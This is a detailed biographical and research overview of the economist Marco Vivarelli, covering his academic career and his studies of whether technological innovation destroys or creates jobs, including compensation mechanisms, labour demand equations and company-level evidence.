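# Marco Vivarelli: career and research on innovation and employment

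## Education, university posts, and advisory and editorial work

Marco Vivarelli (born in Piacenza on 11 February 1963) is an Italian economist who studies whether new technology destroys more jobs than it creates. He is full professor of economics at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore in Milan, where he also directs the Department of Economic Policy. He has published on this question since 1988, when an Italian journal carried his article on how earlier economists had treated technical progress and employment. In his current curriculum vitae, Vivarelli (2026) names four fields of research: the economics of innovation, the economics of AI, entrepreneurship, and applied microeconometrics (statistical work on data about individual companies or people). In January 2024, Vivarelli (2024) listed all of these except the economics of AI.

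Technological unemployment is the loss of jobs that occurs when an innovation lets a company make the same output with less labour. A compensation mechanism is a market process, such as falling prices or new investment, that may offset those losses by creating jobs. A process innovation is a new way of making an existing good or service, often with less labour. A product innovation is a new or improved good or service, which may create demand and jobs. Economists have long thought that product innovations are better for employment than process innovations. According to *Unemployment, Structural Change and Globalization*, a training text of the International Labour Office (ILO), the secretariat of the United Nations' labour agency, even Marx, the most severe critic of compensation theory, accepted that new products create jobs.

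### Education

Vivarelli took his first degree at Bocconi University in Milan in 1987, graduating with full marks and honours after a five-year course in economic and social disciplines. His first doctorate came from the Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU) at the University of Sussex, a centre that studies how science and technology change and affect the economy. Vivarelli (2020), in *Curriculum Vitae di Marco Vivarelli*, dates this doctorate to 1991 and gives the thesis title as "Technology and Employment: The Economic Theory and the Empirical Evidence". The University of Pavia awarded him a second doctorate in 1992 for a thesis on the birth of firms in Italy.

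Some sources date the Sussex doctorate to 1992, but SPRU's own records support 1991. Lang and Pujols (2016), in *A SPRU history based on bibliometric analysis*, listed all 350 doctoral theses they could trace at the unit between 1971 and 2014, with Vivarelli's under 1991. They explain that such dates vary because some records use the day the student submitted the thesis, some the day the corrections came in, and others the graduation. This probably accounts for the one-year difference.

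Neither Vivarelli's CVs nor SPRU's list of theses lists his supervisor at Sussex. The supervisor is usually said to have been Christopher Freeman, an economist and director of SPRU whose work on definitions of research and development (R&D) led to the Frascati Manual of 1963, according to SPRU's anniversary brochure. Freeman wrote the preface to *The Economics of Technology and Employment* (1995), in which Vivarelli returned to the subject of his thesis and concluded that market forces replace only some of the jobs that labour-saving technology removes. Freeman called the book "an exceptionally valuable contribution". These close intellectual ties make it plausible that Freeman supervised the thesis, but they don't prove it.

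The two theses cover the two lines of research he has followed ever since. The Pavia thesis also became a book, under the same title, in 1994. Several of his later co-authors also studied at Sussex. Luigi Marengo finished there in the same year as Vivarelli, and Rinaldo Evangelista, Enrico Santarelli and Roberto Simonetti finished in 1996.

### University posts

He began teaching at Bocconi on a contract in November 1991 and added a short appointment at the University of Sassari, in Sardinia, the following autumn. On 1 April 1993 he joined the Università Cattolica as a *ricercatore*, roughly an assistant professor, at its campus in Piacenza, his home town. He has been at that university ever since, except in 1998/99, when he held his first associate professorship at the University of Calabria, in the far south of Italy. He returned to Piacenza as an associate professor in November 1999.

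Vivarelli became a full professor in two steps, as the Italian system then required. In April 2002 he became *professore straordinario*, a full professor on a three-year probation, and in April 2005 he was confirmed as *professore ordinario*. Most summaries date his full professorship from 2002. On 1 November 2014 he moved from Piacenza to the main campus in Milan.

On the day of that move he also became director of the Institute of Economic Policy in the Faculty of Economics. He has directed the Department of Economic Policy since 2018, according to *Marco Vivarelli*, his member page at Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars. He now heads the university's doctoral school as the rector's delegate, and he teaches in a doctoral programme that the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa runs with the Université Côte d'Azur in Nice.

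### Staff posts and consultancies

Vivarelli has held staff posts at two international bodies and has also worked for international bodies as an outside adviser. Short biographies tend not to distinguish between these roles.

Vivarelli worked first for the ILO, as an external collaborator for almost two years and then as a research economist at its Geneva headquarters from March 1997 to February 1998. While there, he published an article with Samanta Padalino on how many jobs economic growth brings in the seven largest Western economies. He later returned as senior research economist and coordinator of a research project until May 2005, but sources disagree about when this post began. *Short bio and info*, the biography on his homepage, gives June 2002, as do his 2020 CV and his profile on the website of IZA, a research network in labour economics. His 2024 and 2026 CVs give February. The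 June date fits slightly better with the 2020 CV, which lists him as an adviser to a European Commission institute in Seville until that month, though he could have held both roles at once.

Vivarelli's other employer was the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies, part of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service. He was a senior scientist there from July to December 2007 and again from July 2008 to February 2009, fourteen months in total. During the second period he organised a workshop on R&D in small and medium-sized companies.

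Vivarelli was also a consultant to the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank in 2011–12 and to the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 2012–13. He continued to work for the European Commission from outside, with the Seville institute until 2012 and with a statistics unit at Ispra, in northern Italy, until 2014.

Vivarelli has also worked on research contracts. The Joint Research Centre paid €47,708 for a study of corporate R&D and employment in 2015–16, and it is paying €53,400 for one on automation that runs from 2024 to 2026. From 2020 to 2023 he led a project on technological change and employment, funded by a €606,603 grant from the Italian research ministry. All three sums are much smaller than the budget he managed in Geneva.

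### The ILO project on globalisation

On his return to the ILO, Vivarelli coordinated the project "Understanding Globalization, Employment and Poverty Reduction", which had a budget of US$1,339,078. It was part of a wider programme funded by Britain's Department for International Development. Vivarelli and the ILO economist Eddy Lee edited two volumes from the project, one in 2004 and one in 2006.

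Lee and Vivarelli (2006) drew the results together in *The Social Impact of Globalisation in the Developing Countries*. They defined globalisation narrowly, as an actual rise in trade and foreign direct investment, and left aside policies that governments announce but may never carry out. They then compared the evidence with two standard predictions of trade theory. In the Heckscher-Ohlin model, a poor country with plenty of labour will specialise in labour-intensive goods once it opens up, and so employ more people. Under the Stolper-Samuelson theorem, demand for low-skilled workers will also rise and income inequality within the country will fall.

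Their main conclusion was that neither outcome is automatic, because employment equals output divided by output per worker and so grows only if output grows faster than productivity. If opening to trade raises a country's output by 5% and, by bringing in better machines, raises output per worker by 7%, employment falls by about 2%. Imports may also put local producers out of business, and the workers they lay off may end up in informal jobs that hide unemployment.

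The evidence they gathered is mixed in this way. Vincenzo Spiezia, one of the project's contributors, compared how much labour went into exported, imported and untraded manufactures in 39 developing countries. More trade meant more employment in 21 of them and less in the other 18. The comparison excludes workers who move from manufacturing into farming or services, so it cannot show what happened to total employment. It still casts doubt on the idea that trade always creates jobs where labour is plentiful.

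Lee and Vivarelli found that trade and foreign investment were not the main causes of growing income gaps within developing countries. They saw signs, however, that imported machinery can widen these gaps in the early stages of opening to trade, because it raises demand for skilled workers. Trade also seemed to help growth and reduce absolute poverty, with important exceptions, especially in sub-Saharan Africa.

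Lee and Vivarelli advised "controlled liberalization", meaning gradual opening with extra caution over financial capital flows, together with spending on education and safety nets for those who lose out. Part of the case for going slowly is weaker than it looks. They cite work by Jean-Baptiste Gros in which employment grew most in countries that had not globalised at all, but they note that this was mainly because productivity there had not improved. Few governments would want job growth that depends on stagnant productivity. The countries that globalised slowly are a stronger example because their output and productivity grew in better balance.

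Trade and foreign investment threatened jobs in poor countries largely where they brought in labour-saving machines. This is the same problem of process innovation that arises in Vivarelli's main subject, innovation and employment.

### Affiliations, journals and honours

Two of his best-known affiliations have changed, and older biographies still list the previous ones. In May 2016 he became a Professorial Fellow at UNU-MERIT, a United Nations University institute in Maastricht that studies innovation. UNU-MERIT's web page *Prof. Dr Marco Vivarelli* now lists him as an "Affiliated Researcher", as does his 2026 CV, although the biography further down the page still uses the earlier title.

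Vivarelli joined IZA, then called the Institute for the Study of Labor, in Bonn as a research fellow in November 2002. Many of his articles first appeared in its discussion paper series, where economists circulate work before a journal accepts it. In February 2025 the Deutsche Post Foundation, which ran the institute, announced in *Strategic Realignment of the Deutsche Post Stiftung* (2025) that it would close the Bonn operation at the end of the year because the logistics company DHL had stopped funding the foundation. The Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER) has run IZA's network of researchers since January 2026, according to IZA's own history. The network, now called the IZA@LISER Network, has more than 2,000 scholars, including Vivarelli. The company behind the Bonn institute is in liquidation.

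He is also a fellow of the Global Labor Organization, another network of labour economists, and sits on the scientific advisory board of the Austrian Institute of Economic Research in Vienna. He earlier held visiting and honorary positions at the Max Planck Institute of Economics in Jena (2004–09) and the University of Warwick (2005–12), and returned to SPRU as an honorary professor (2010–13).

Vivarelli's longest editorial association is with *Small Business Economics*, a journal on new and small companies. He joined its editorial board in 1993 and has been one of its editors since January 2005. He has been an associate editor of *Industrial and Corporate Change* since January 2009 and editor-in-chief of the *Eurasian Business Review* since January 2010. He has also published in all three journals. His honours are an Italian knighthood, the Cavaliere al Merito della Repubblica (2009), and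 membership of the Academia Europaea (2019) and of the European Academy of Sciences and Arts (2022).

### New firms and research partners

The Pavia thesis began his second line of research, on how new firms start and whether they last. With Santarelli and the American economist David Audretsch, he followed 1,570 new Italian manufacturing firms, each with at least one employee, for six years. The risk of closure rose during the first two years and then declined, and 59.1% of the firms were still operating at the end. In *Entrepreneurship in Advanced and Developing Countries* (Vivarelli, 2012), a background paper for a World Bank report, he compared this with studies from other countries. In many of those countries more than half of new firms close within five years, so the Italian firms did rather well. He attributed the failures to the mix of people called "entrepreneurs", who include a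 few innovators, many imitators, some over-optimistic gamblers, and people who start a business because they cannot find a job. He half-seriously proposed replacing the word with "founder", a more modest term. He concluded that governments should stop encouraging new firms in general and support a selected group of founders, chosen for such things as education, experience in the industry and a real innovation to sell. He developed this argument further in the journal version, *Is entrepreneurship necessarily good?* (Vivarelli, 2013). The evidence does show that founders of this kind tend to do better, but it does not establish that a subsidy would help them, since the most able might well succeed without one.

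Audretsch worked with Vivarelli mainly in the 1990s, on start-ups in Italy and on how small companies benefit from research done elsewhere. Santarelli has worked with him for longer, first on the birth and growth of firms, then on the technical knowledge behind automation and, in a 2026 article, on AI in the European regions.

Mario Pianta was an early collaborator of Vivarelli's on innovation and jobs. They published a study of Italian manufacturing industries with Evangelista in 1996 and later edited *The Employment Impact of Innovation* (2000), which grew out of a workshop in Stockholm.

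Vivarelli's 2026 CV lists twelve people whose doctorates he supervised, eleven of whom also appear there as his co-authors. Mariacristina Piva, who finished in 2001 and now teaches at the Piacenza campus, is his most constant collaborator among them. In their first joint articles, they studied whether new technology and new ways of organising work favour skilled employees over unskilled ones. They later used company data to study how R&D and new machinery affect the number of jobs. Fabio Montobbio, now a colleague in Milan, completed his doctorate in 1999, three years after he and Vivarelli had published an article on the determinants of real wages since the Second World War. With Jacopo Staccioli and Maria Enrica Virgillito, the two have since used patents to look for robot inventions meant to save labour and for the occupations most exposed to them.

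With a separate team, Vincent Van Roy and Daniel Vertesy, Vivarelli published a study of employment in European patenting firms in 2018. Giacomo Damioli then joined them for a series of articles on companies that patent AI technologies and on whether AI is a new technological paradigm, meaning a shared set of technologies and methods that shapes invention across many industries for a long period.

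## Theory and literature reviews: when do lost jobs come back?

In *The Economics of Technology and Employment* (1995), Vivarelli argued that market forces replace only some of the jobs lost to new technology, so governments may need to act. The first half of the book covers economic theory from the classical economists onwards, and the second half presents tests on Italian and American data.

### The classical debate

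During the industrial revolution, English workers broke machines in the name of Ned Ludd in the factory districts and Captain Swing in the countryside. Most economists of the time expected the market to create new jobs for the people whom machines displaced. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, for example, argued in 1803 that these workers would find jobs building the machines. Marx later named these arguments "compensation theory" and attacked most of them.

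In 1821 David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the period, added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles of Political Economy*. In it he gave up his earlier view that machines benefit everyone and accepted that workers had reason to fear them. But he also argued that better machines raise their owners' incomes and so lead to new saving and investment.

Vivarelli (2007), in *Innovation and Employment*, used the scheme from his book to sort these arguments and their modern versions into six compensation mechanisms, and gave the main objections to each. All six describe how the economy might replace the jobs that a process innovation removes when output stays the same. Vivarelli (2012), in *Innovation, Employment and Skills in Advanced and Developing Countries*, used standard production diagrams to show that even most innovations that mainly save capital remove jobs in this way.

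### New machines, lower prices and new investment

When companies order new machines, the machine makers need more workers. Marx objected that a machine is profitable only if it is the product of "far fewer men than it replaces". Suppose a machine lasts ten years and does the work of ten people, saving 100 years of work. If wages are the same everywhere, it must take less than 100 years of work to build to be worth buying. Building it might employ 60 people for a year, but it would then replace ten workers for ten years.

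Machine makers also adopt labour-saving methods themselves, but Vivarelli's main objection is that most new machines replace obsolete ones. He thinks this creates no extra jobs, presumably because the machine makers would have supplied replacements anyway. In *Unemployment, Structural Change and Globalization* he gives the example of telephone companies, which cut jobs sharply when they replaced electromechanical exchanges with electronic ones.

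In Vivarelli's own tests, lower prices were the most effective mechanism. A process innovation reduces the cost of each unit. Companies that face strong competition pass the saving on to their customers, who buy more, and the companies then hire people to meet the demand. The Scottish economist James Steuart wrote in 1767 that machines may take bread from hundreds but also give it to thousands. Whether the new jobs outnumber the lost ones depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

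Suppose an industry employs 100 people, demand for its product has a constant price elasticity *e*, and output per worker rises by 10%. If companies pass on the whole gain, prices fall by a factor of 1.1 and unit sales grow by a factor of 1.1^e. Each worker now makes 1.1 times as much, so employment becomes 100 × 1.1^(e−1), and the industry keeps all its jobs only if *e* is at least 1. If the logarithm of the price falls by only half as much, employment becomes 100 × 1.1^(0.5e−1), and *e* must be at least 2.

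| Price elasticity (*e*) | Employment if companies pass on the whole gain | Employment if they pass on half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.3 | 93.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 95.3 |
| 1.5 | 104.9 | 97.6 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the same innovation creates about five jobs if competition is strong but destroys more than two if companies keep half the gain. Vivarelli therefore stresses the Italian economist Paolo Sylos Labini's objection that a few dominant companies don't have to cut their prices when their costs fall.

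Jobs that disappear from one industry may reappear in another. At an elasticity of 0.5 and full price cuts, customers spend 4.7% less on the product and can spend that money on other things. But the 4.7 workers who lost their jobs stop spending, and if prices only cover wages, the two sums are equal. John Stuart Mill made this objection in 1848, and Malthus and Sismondi had made similar ones before him. Vivarelli concludes that lower prices must make up for the lost wages before they can add jobs. Savings or unemployment benefits would reduce the effect, since people who lose their jobs could still spend something.

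Demand may also respond slowly, because companies that expect bad times put off spending. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz (2025), in *New Technologies and Employment*, argue that a delay is enough to cause lasting unemployment. New process innovations keep arriving, so some workers are always waiting for the jobs that should replace those they lost.

Companies can keep as profit whatever savings they do not pass on in lower prices, and they create jobs if they invest it. Weak competition therefore hampers the price mechanism but leaves companies more profit to invest. Vivarelli objects that this argument assumes companies will invest all of the extra profit immediately. It rests on Say's law, the doctrine that supply creates its own demand, but pessimistic investors may wait. He also cites Marx, who expected companies to spend a growing share of their capital on machines and materials rather than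 wages. If the new investment saves labour, it brings back only some of the jobs.

### Lower wages, higher incomes and new products

Displaced workers who compete for jobs may push wages down until employers find it worth hiring them, or even return to methods that use more labour. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell applied this reasoning to technological unemployment at the start of the twentieth century, and later economists built it into formal models. Vivarelli has two objections. The first, which comes from Keynes, is that lower wages also reduce spending, so employers expect to sell less and hire fewer people. The second is that these models assume companies can freely replace machines with workers, whereas new technology tends to build on earlier technology and is hard to reverse. For example, a bank that has moved its records onto computers is unlikely to return to paper ledgers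 because clerks' wages have fallen slightly.

Workers may instead win a share of the productivity gains through higher wages, and their spending then creates jobs for others. Economists in the tradition of Keynes proposed this mechanism, which conflicts with the previous one because that one depends on wages falling. Vivarelli accepts that it worked well in the 1950s and 1960s, when unions bargained for a regular share of the gains and mass production went along with mass consumption. But he argues that labour markets have since become more competitive and wages no longer follow productivity in the same way.

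In Vivarelli's view, new products are still the most powerful counterweight to labour-saving process innovation. They create jobs when they open up new industries, but they also displace older products, as smartphones displaced cameras, music players and fax machines. Some new products need far more labour than others. He usually compares the car, which created a great many jobs, with the home computer, which created far fewer. Companies often introduce new products and new processes together, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart.

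Vivarelli has changed how he classifies product innovation. *The empirics of technology, employment and occupations* (Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues, 2023), a review he co-authored, treats it as a separate form of innovation, no longer as a mechanism that compensates for jobs lost to process innovation. This is clearer, because a new product may be unrelated to the innovation that eliminated the jobs.

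### Tests on whole economies

For the 1995 book, Vivarelli built a statistical model of a national economy that covered the direct job losses from process innovation, the compensation mechanisms and the jobs created by new products. He estimated its equations together using three-stage least squares, a method for variables that influence one another, as prices, wages, demand and employment do.

He applied the model to Italy and the United States for 1960–1988. In both countries, lower prices were the most effective compensation mechanism. In the United States, where the economy was more oriented towards new products, technology had a positive relationship with employment. In Italy, process innovation prevailed, and the compensation mechanisms could not make up for the jobs it removed.

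Simonetti, Taylor and Vivarelli (2000) then estimated the model for the United States, Italy, France and Japan over 1965–1993, in a chapter of Pianta and Vivarelli's collection *The Employment Impact of Innovation*. In his 2007 survey, Vivarelli reported that the most effective mechanisms had been lower prices and higher incomes, especially in Europe until the mid-1980s. That timing fits his view that the post-war wage bargain later broke down. Lower wages helped in the flexible American labour market, and product innovation clearly created jobs only in the United States.

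Montobbio and colleagues describe the same results more cautiously. They confirm the general role of lower prices, but report a clear link between new technology and falling prices only in France and the United States. They also find some sign that new products created jobs in France. The lack of a clear price link in Italy weakens the book's finding there, because innovation must lower prices before lower prices can bring jobs back.

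Other models of whole economies disagree just as much. Peter Sinclair (1981), using American estimates, found strong evidence for the wage mechanism and none for the price mechanism, nearly the reverse of Vivarelli's result. Whitley and Wilson (1982) forecast that compensation in Britain would more than replace the jobs lost by 1990, with lower prices accounting for over half of the compensation. When they made a new forecast for 1985–95 that included office automation and the public sector, they found that compensation would replace 280,000 jobs, leaving a net loss of 288,000.

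Vivarelli has acknowledged that such estimates are hard to trust. No single figure measures a country's technology well. R&D spending may lead to nothing, and patent counts give trivial inventions the same weight as major ones. Employment also depends on the business cycle, labour law and working hours. If technology cuts the labour needed per unit by 20% and each employee also works 20% fewer hours, the number of employees does not change, and the innovation wrongly appears harmless. National totals may also hide opposite changes in different industries. One can also object that each of his two studies covers only 29 years, which is little data for telling so many mechanisms apart.

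To account for working hours, Vivarelli compared economic growth with total hours worked. From 1976 to 1996 the American economy grew by 70% and total hours by 48%. The French economy grew by 47% over the same years while total hours fell by 9%, and hours also fell in West Germany, Italy and Britain over broadly similar periods. He took this as a sign that technology in Europe had a labour-saving bias. The figures fit that explanation but do not establish it, because the American labour force was also growing faster and would have supplied more hours whatever the technology.

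His earlier article with Padalino, on the seven largest Western economies between 1960 and 1994, gives a more balanced picture. In the long run, North America created many jobs and Europe only a moderate number. In manufacturing, growth created new jobs only in Japan. From year to year, however, employment still rose and fell with output in both North America and Europe.

### The optimists' case

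Many economists expect the market to replace the lost jobs in full, and they have good evidence. Richard Layard and Stephen Nickell (1985) estimated how strongly demand for labour in Britain responds to changes in real wages relative to productivity. They found an elasticity of 0.9, which they considered high enough to rule out technology as a cause of British unemployment. Nickell and Kong (1989) found that in seven of the nine British industries they examined, demand was elastic enough for new technology to raise employment.

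Later studies had similar results. Horst Feldmann (2013) compared 21 industrial countries between 1985 and 2009 and found that innovation, measured by patents, raised unemployment for a time but not in the long run. Gregory and colleagues (2019) found that in 238 European regions between 1999 and 2010, machines that took over routine tasks displaced many workers, but more jobs were created than lost because cheaper products raised demand and people spent part of the extra income locally. Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots reduced manufacturing employment in Germany between 1994 and 2014, but gains in other sectors made up for it.

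Vivarelli agrees that compensation happens. He criticised Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) for relying on anecdotes about job losses and neglecting the jobs that follow, and he saw no sign of an end of work in the United States. But he argues that compensation depends on institutions and market conditions, so nobody can assume beforehand that it will be complete. Some optimistic results also depend on assuming the conditions needed for compensation. In Nickell and Kong's model, as he notes, companies pass on all their cost savings. In the illustration above, at an elasticity of 1.5, that assumption alone turns a loss of 2.4 jobs into a gain of 4.9.

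This reply is weaker against the European and German studies, which measure job gains outside the industries that automate. Their results suggest that compensation was complete in those places and years, though it may not be with the next technology. Vivarelli's position is hard to refute partly because almost any outcome is consistent with a list of six mechanisms, each with its obstacles. The list does not predict how many jobs will come back, or how soon.

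He gives much the same answer to the best-known recent theory, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their theory, machines displace workers, but three forces can restore employment: higher productivity, capital accumulation, and the "reinstatement" of labour in new tasks. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz match these with lower prices, new investment and new products, and argue that the same market and institutional failures can weaken them. The first two matches are close, but the third is looser, because a new task for people, such as checking a machine's work, can arise without a new product.

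### How the conclusions of his reviews changed

In 2007 Vivarelli concluded that compensation is always at work but that neither theory nor evidence gave economists a clear-cut verdict on its size. His next survey, *Innovation, Employment and Skills in Advanced and Developing Countries*, appeared in the *Journal of Economic Issues* in 2014. In the 2012 working paper on which it is based, he was more positive about the evidence, though not about the theory. Most of the recent studies of companies supported a link between innovation and higher employment, especially when they measured innovation by R&D or new products and looked at high-tech industries.

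Vivarelli thought new technology was more likely to cause a net loss of jobs in developing countries than in rich ones, because developing countries import most of their technology as machines and develop few new products of their own. Weak competition may also keep their prices up, and people who profit from the new machines may invest abroad or buy imported luxuries. He described the evidence that new technology favours skilled workers as "large, robust, and proven" across industries and rich countries.

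Vivarelli's review with Montobbio, Staccioli and Virgillito came out online in December 2023 and in the *Journal of Economic Surveys* a year later. They still find a positive link between technology and employment, but now call it small and warn of job losses in traditional industries and in those that buy new machines from others. They are also less sure about skills. Some newer studies find no advantage for skilled workers, and others suggest that the effect depends on how routine a person's tasks are. A radiologist, for instance, may hand the reading of X-rays to a machine and go on making other diagnoses. The review therefore gives much more space than Vivarelli had to which occupations change and what happens to wages and working conditions.

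They found the evidence on AI mixed, with white-collar and service jobs more exposed than in earlier waves of automation, and thought it was too early to detect large effects on employment. Few companies had adopted AI when they wrote this, so their findings provide little evidence about the much more capable systems that have followed.

Neither the 2012 survey nor the 2023 review pools its studies statistically, so "positive" and "small" are the authors' judgements of a varied literature. The 2023 review finds that the studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of innovation. Studies that use R&D and patents, which mostly reflect new products, tend to find job gains. Studies of robots or the replacement of old machinery mostly measure process innovation and more often find losses.

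## Company and industry data: which innovations create jobs?

Much of Vivarelli's own evidence on this disagreement comes from a labour demand equation, which relates a company's or industry's employment to its output, wages, investment and innovation. He and his co-authors usually follow the same companies for several years, so they can compare each company with its past as well as with other companies.

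### The labour demand equation

A typical version is:

employmentₜ = *a* × employmentₜ₋₁ + *b* × outputₜ + *c* × wageₜ + *d* × investmentₜ + *g* × innovationₜ + *f* + *u*

The subscript *t* stands for the year. Most variables are logarithms, so a variable's coefficient is roughly the percentage by which employment changes when that variable rises by 1%.

- Employment is the number of employees. Last year's figure is there because hiring and dismissing people takes time, and *a* measures how slowly the company adjusts.
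- Output is sales or value added. Companies that produce more need more people, so *b* should be positive.
- The wage is the labour cost per employee, and *c* should be negative.
- Investment is spending on buildings and equipment. Some of the studies omit it, or use part of it to measure innovation.
- Innovation may be R&D spending, patents or purchases of new machinery. Its coefficient, *g*, is the one of interest.
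- The term *f* stands for anything permanent about the company, such as good management, and *u* for everything else that varies from year to year.

In theory *g* could have either sign. Piva and Vivarelli derive their equation from a model of a company that makes its product with labour and capital and maximises its profit:

ln L = ln Y − σ ln(W/P) + (σ − 1) ln α

L is labour, Y is output, W/P is the wage relative to the price of the product, and α is the productivity of labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the company can swap workers for machines. At a given output and wage, an innovation that raises α increases employment if σ is above 1, because the company replaces some of its machines with workers, and reduces employment if σ is below 1. The model assumes that σ is above 1, but the estimated *g* can still be negative.

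The coefficient *g* gives only the effect within a year. If a company permanently innovates more, its employment keeps adjusting until this year's figure equals last year's. Setting the two equal and solving the equation gives a long-run effect of *g*/(1 − *a*). Piva and Vivarelli included both this year's and last year's innovative investment, with coefficients of 0.005 and −0.003, and estimated *a* at 0.86:

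(0.005 − 0.003) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.0143

A company that permanently invested 10% more in innovation would therefore have 0.14% more employees in the long run. The average company in the sample had 271 employees and spent about 2.35 billion lire (€1.2 million) a year on innovative investment. Permanently doubling that investment would be associated with about three extra jobs. The estimate is also imprecise. If *a* were one standard error lower (0.82) or higher (0.90), the long-run effect would be 0.011 or 0.020.

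Estimating *a* is difficult because a well-managed company may employ more people than others every year, so last year's employment partly reflects *f*. Ordinary least squares does not account for this and overestimates *a* (0.93 in the Italian data). Measuring each company against its own average removes *f* but makes *a* too low when the data cover only a few years (0.52). Vivarelli and his co-authors therefore prefer GMM-SYS, which combines two sets of equations. One set relates year-to-year changes, which cancels out *f*, and uses the levels of earlier years to predict those changes. The other relates levels and uses earlier changes to predict them. This gives an estimate of 0.86, which lies between the two biased figures, as expected.

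### Italian manufacturing

Vivarelli, Evangelista and Pianta (1996), in *Innovation and employment in the Italian manufacturing industry*, combined industry statistics with companies' answers to an official innovation survey, using data from the 1980s and early 1990s. They found that innovation displaced labour and was accompanied by a marked increase in the use of fixed capital. They attributed the overall job loss to the dominance of process innovation and of embodied technological change, meaning new technology that companies acquire by buying machinery and equipment. They found the opposite pattern in some industries with more design, engineering and new products.

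Falling demand may explain part of this result. According to *Unemployment, Structural Change and Globalization*, Italian investment and innovation went largely into restructuring traditional industries. A company in trouble may both cut jobs and buy labour-saving machines, and it is hard to tell from a survey of innovators whether the machines caused the job cuts. In six leading economies taken together, by contrast, the industries that invested and innovated most during the 1980s also had faster growth in output and jobs.

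In a 2005 article, Piva and Vivarelli studied Italian manufacturing again and found the small job gain calculated above. They followed 575 companies with at least 11 employees from 1992 to 1997, using surveys by the investment bank Mediocredito Centrale. They measured innovation by the part of its investment that each company judged innovative, excluding formal R&D. This measure suits Italy, where companies innovated mainly through new machinery. The gain remained when they allowed for industry, company size and region.

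The two Italian studies seem to conflict, since both deal largely with purchased machinery. One likely reason is that the 2005 measure mixes different kinds of investment. Almost 90% of the companies that made innovative investments saw them as a way to improve existing products, and 36% as a way to introduce new ones. The survey also recorded how much of the investment replaced old equipment and how much added new equipment, but Piva and Vivarelli combined the two. The small job gain they found could combine losses from replacement with larger gains from expansion.

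Their sample also over-represents companies that survived. It includes only companies with data for all six years and excludes many that merged, so it omits any that closed because a rival had innovated.

### European companies with patents

*Innovation and Employment in Patenting Firms* (Van Roy, Vertesy and Vivarelli, 2015) covers 19,978 companies in 22 European countries from 2003 to 2012. The journal version, *Technology and employment* (2018), has the same main findings.

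They gave more weight to patents that later patents cited. To calculate a patent's weight, they added one to its citations in the first three years, then divided the total by the highest number of citations for any patent in the same technical field and year. If the most cited patent has 20 citations, a patent with four has a weight of 0.25 and a patent with none has a weight of 0.05. About three quarters of the patents had no citations. They related jobs to the patents of three years earlier, to allow time for an invention to affect employment.

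The coefficient on weighted patents was 0.050. Van Roy and colleagues take this to mean that a company that doubles its patents will have 5% more employees. Calculated on a logarithmic scale, the increase is closer to 3.5% in the first year, and about 11% in the long run if the company keeps up the higher rate. A simple patent count gave almost the same coefficient, but with about twice the uncertainty, so it was not statistically significant.

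The researchers had to drop almost 60% of the companies they had originally matched to patents because accounts were missing. Italian companies make up 30% of the remaining sample, but excluding them hardly changed the results.

### European industries

Giovanni Dosi, an economist at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, worked with Piva, Virgillito and Vivarelli on *Embodied and disembodied technological change* (2021). They used data on 41 industries in 19 European countries from 1998 to 2016 and divided the industries into two groups. Supplier industries, such as pharmaceuticals, electronics, machinery and software, do much of the R&D and make new equipment for others. User industries, such as food, clothing, cars, retail and banking, mostly buy their technology.

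In their model, a user industry scraps an old machine when a new one would pay for itself soon enough through lower labour costs. A machine that costs €90,000 and saves €30,000 a year pays for itself in three years, so a company that wants its money back within four years will buy it. Higher wages increase the saving and so speed up replacement. The model predicts that R&D will raise employment among suppliers, and that among users, investment in extra capacity will raise employment while replacement will lower it.

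The table shows the estimates from the three studies that use the labour demand equation, with standard errors in brackets. The long-run effects for patents and for the European industries come from applying the formula above to the published coefficients.

| Study | Innovation measure | Coefficient | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piva and Vivarelli | Innovative investment, this year and last | 0.005 (0.002), −0.003 (0.002) | 0.014 |
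| Van Roy and colleagues | Patents, all companies | 0.050 (0.021) | 0.15 |
| Van Roy and colleagues | Patents, high- and medium-tech manufacturing | 0.080 (0.025) | 0.24 |
| Van Roy and colleagues | Patents, low-tech manufacturing | 0.001 (0.038) | 0.00 |
| Van Roy and colleagues | Patents, services | 0.058 (0.040) | 0.14 |
| Dosi and colleagues | R&D, supplier industries | 0.011 (0.006) | 0.09 |
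| Dosi and colleagues | Expansion, user industries | 0.005 (0.002) | 0.14 |
| Dosi and colleagues | Replacement, user industries | −0.064 (0.011) | −1.78 |

All three effects in the industry study have the sign the model predicts. Dosi and colleagues describe the two gains as "barely significant" and the loss from replacement as "highly significant".

There are reasons to treat the loss with caution. National accounts do not record which machines replaced old ones, so Dosi and colleagues used depreciation to estimate replacement. If an industry invests €100 million while its equipment loses €70 million in value, they count €70 million as replacement and the other €30 million as expansion. They acknowledge that tax and accounting rules affect depreciation figures. An industry that lets its machines wear out without replacing them would still have high depreciation, and it would probably be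 losing jobs already.

The long-run figure is also implausible. It implies that 1% more replacement eventually cuts employment by 1.8%, even if output does not change. The figure is so large because *a* is 0.964 in the user industries, so the formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies any error.

The estimate also depends on the method. Ordinary least squares gave a coefficient of −0.018, while comparing each industry with its own average gave −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. In an earlier version of the paper, Dosi and colleagues (2019) called the negative effect "statistically less robust". The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

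### Are the gains confined to high technology?

The clearest job gains are in high- and medium-tech manufacturing. Greenhalgh and colleagues (2001) also found that R&D raised employment in British companies between 1987 and 1994, but only in high-tech industries. Bogliacino, Piva and Vivarelli (2012) followed 677 European companies between 1990 and 2008 and found that R&D created jobs in high-tech manufacturing and in services, but not in traditional manufacturing.

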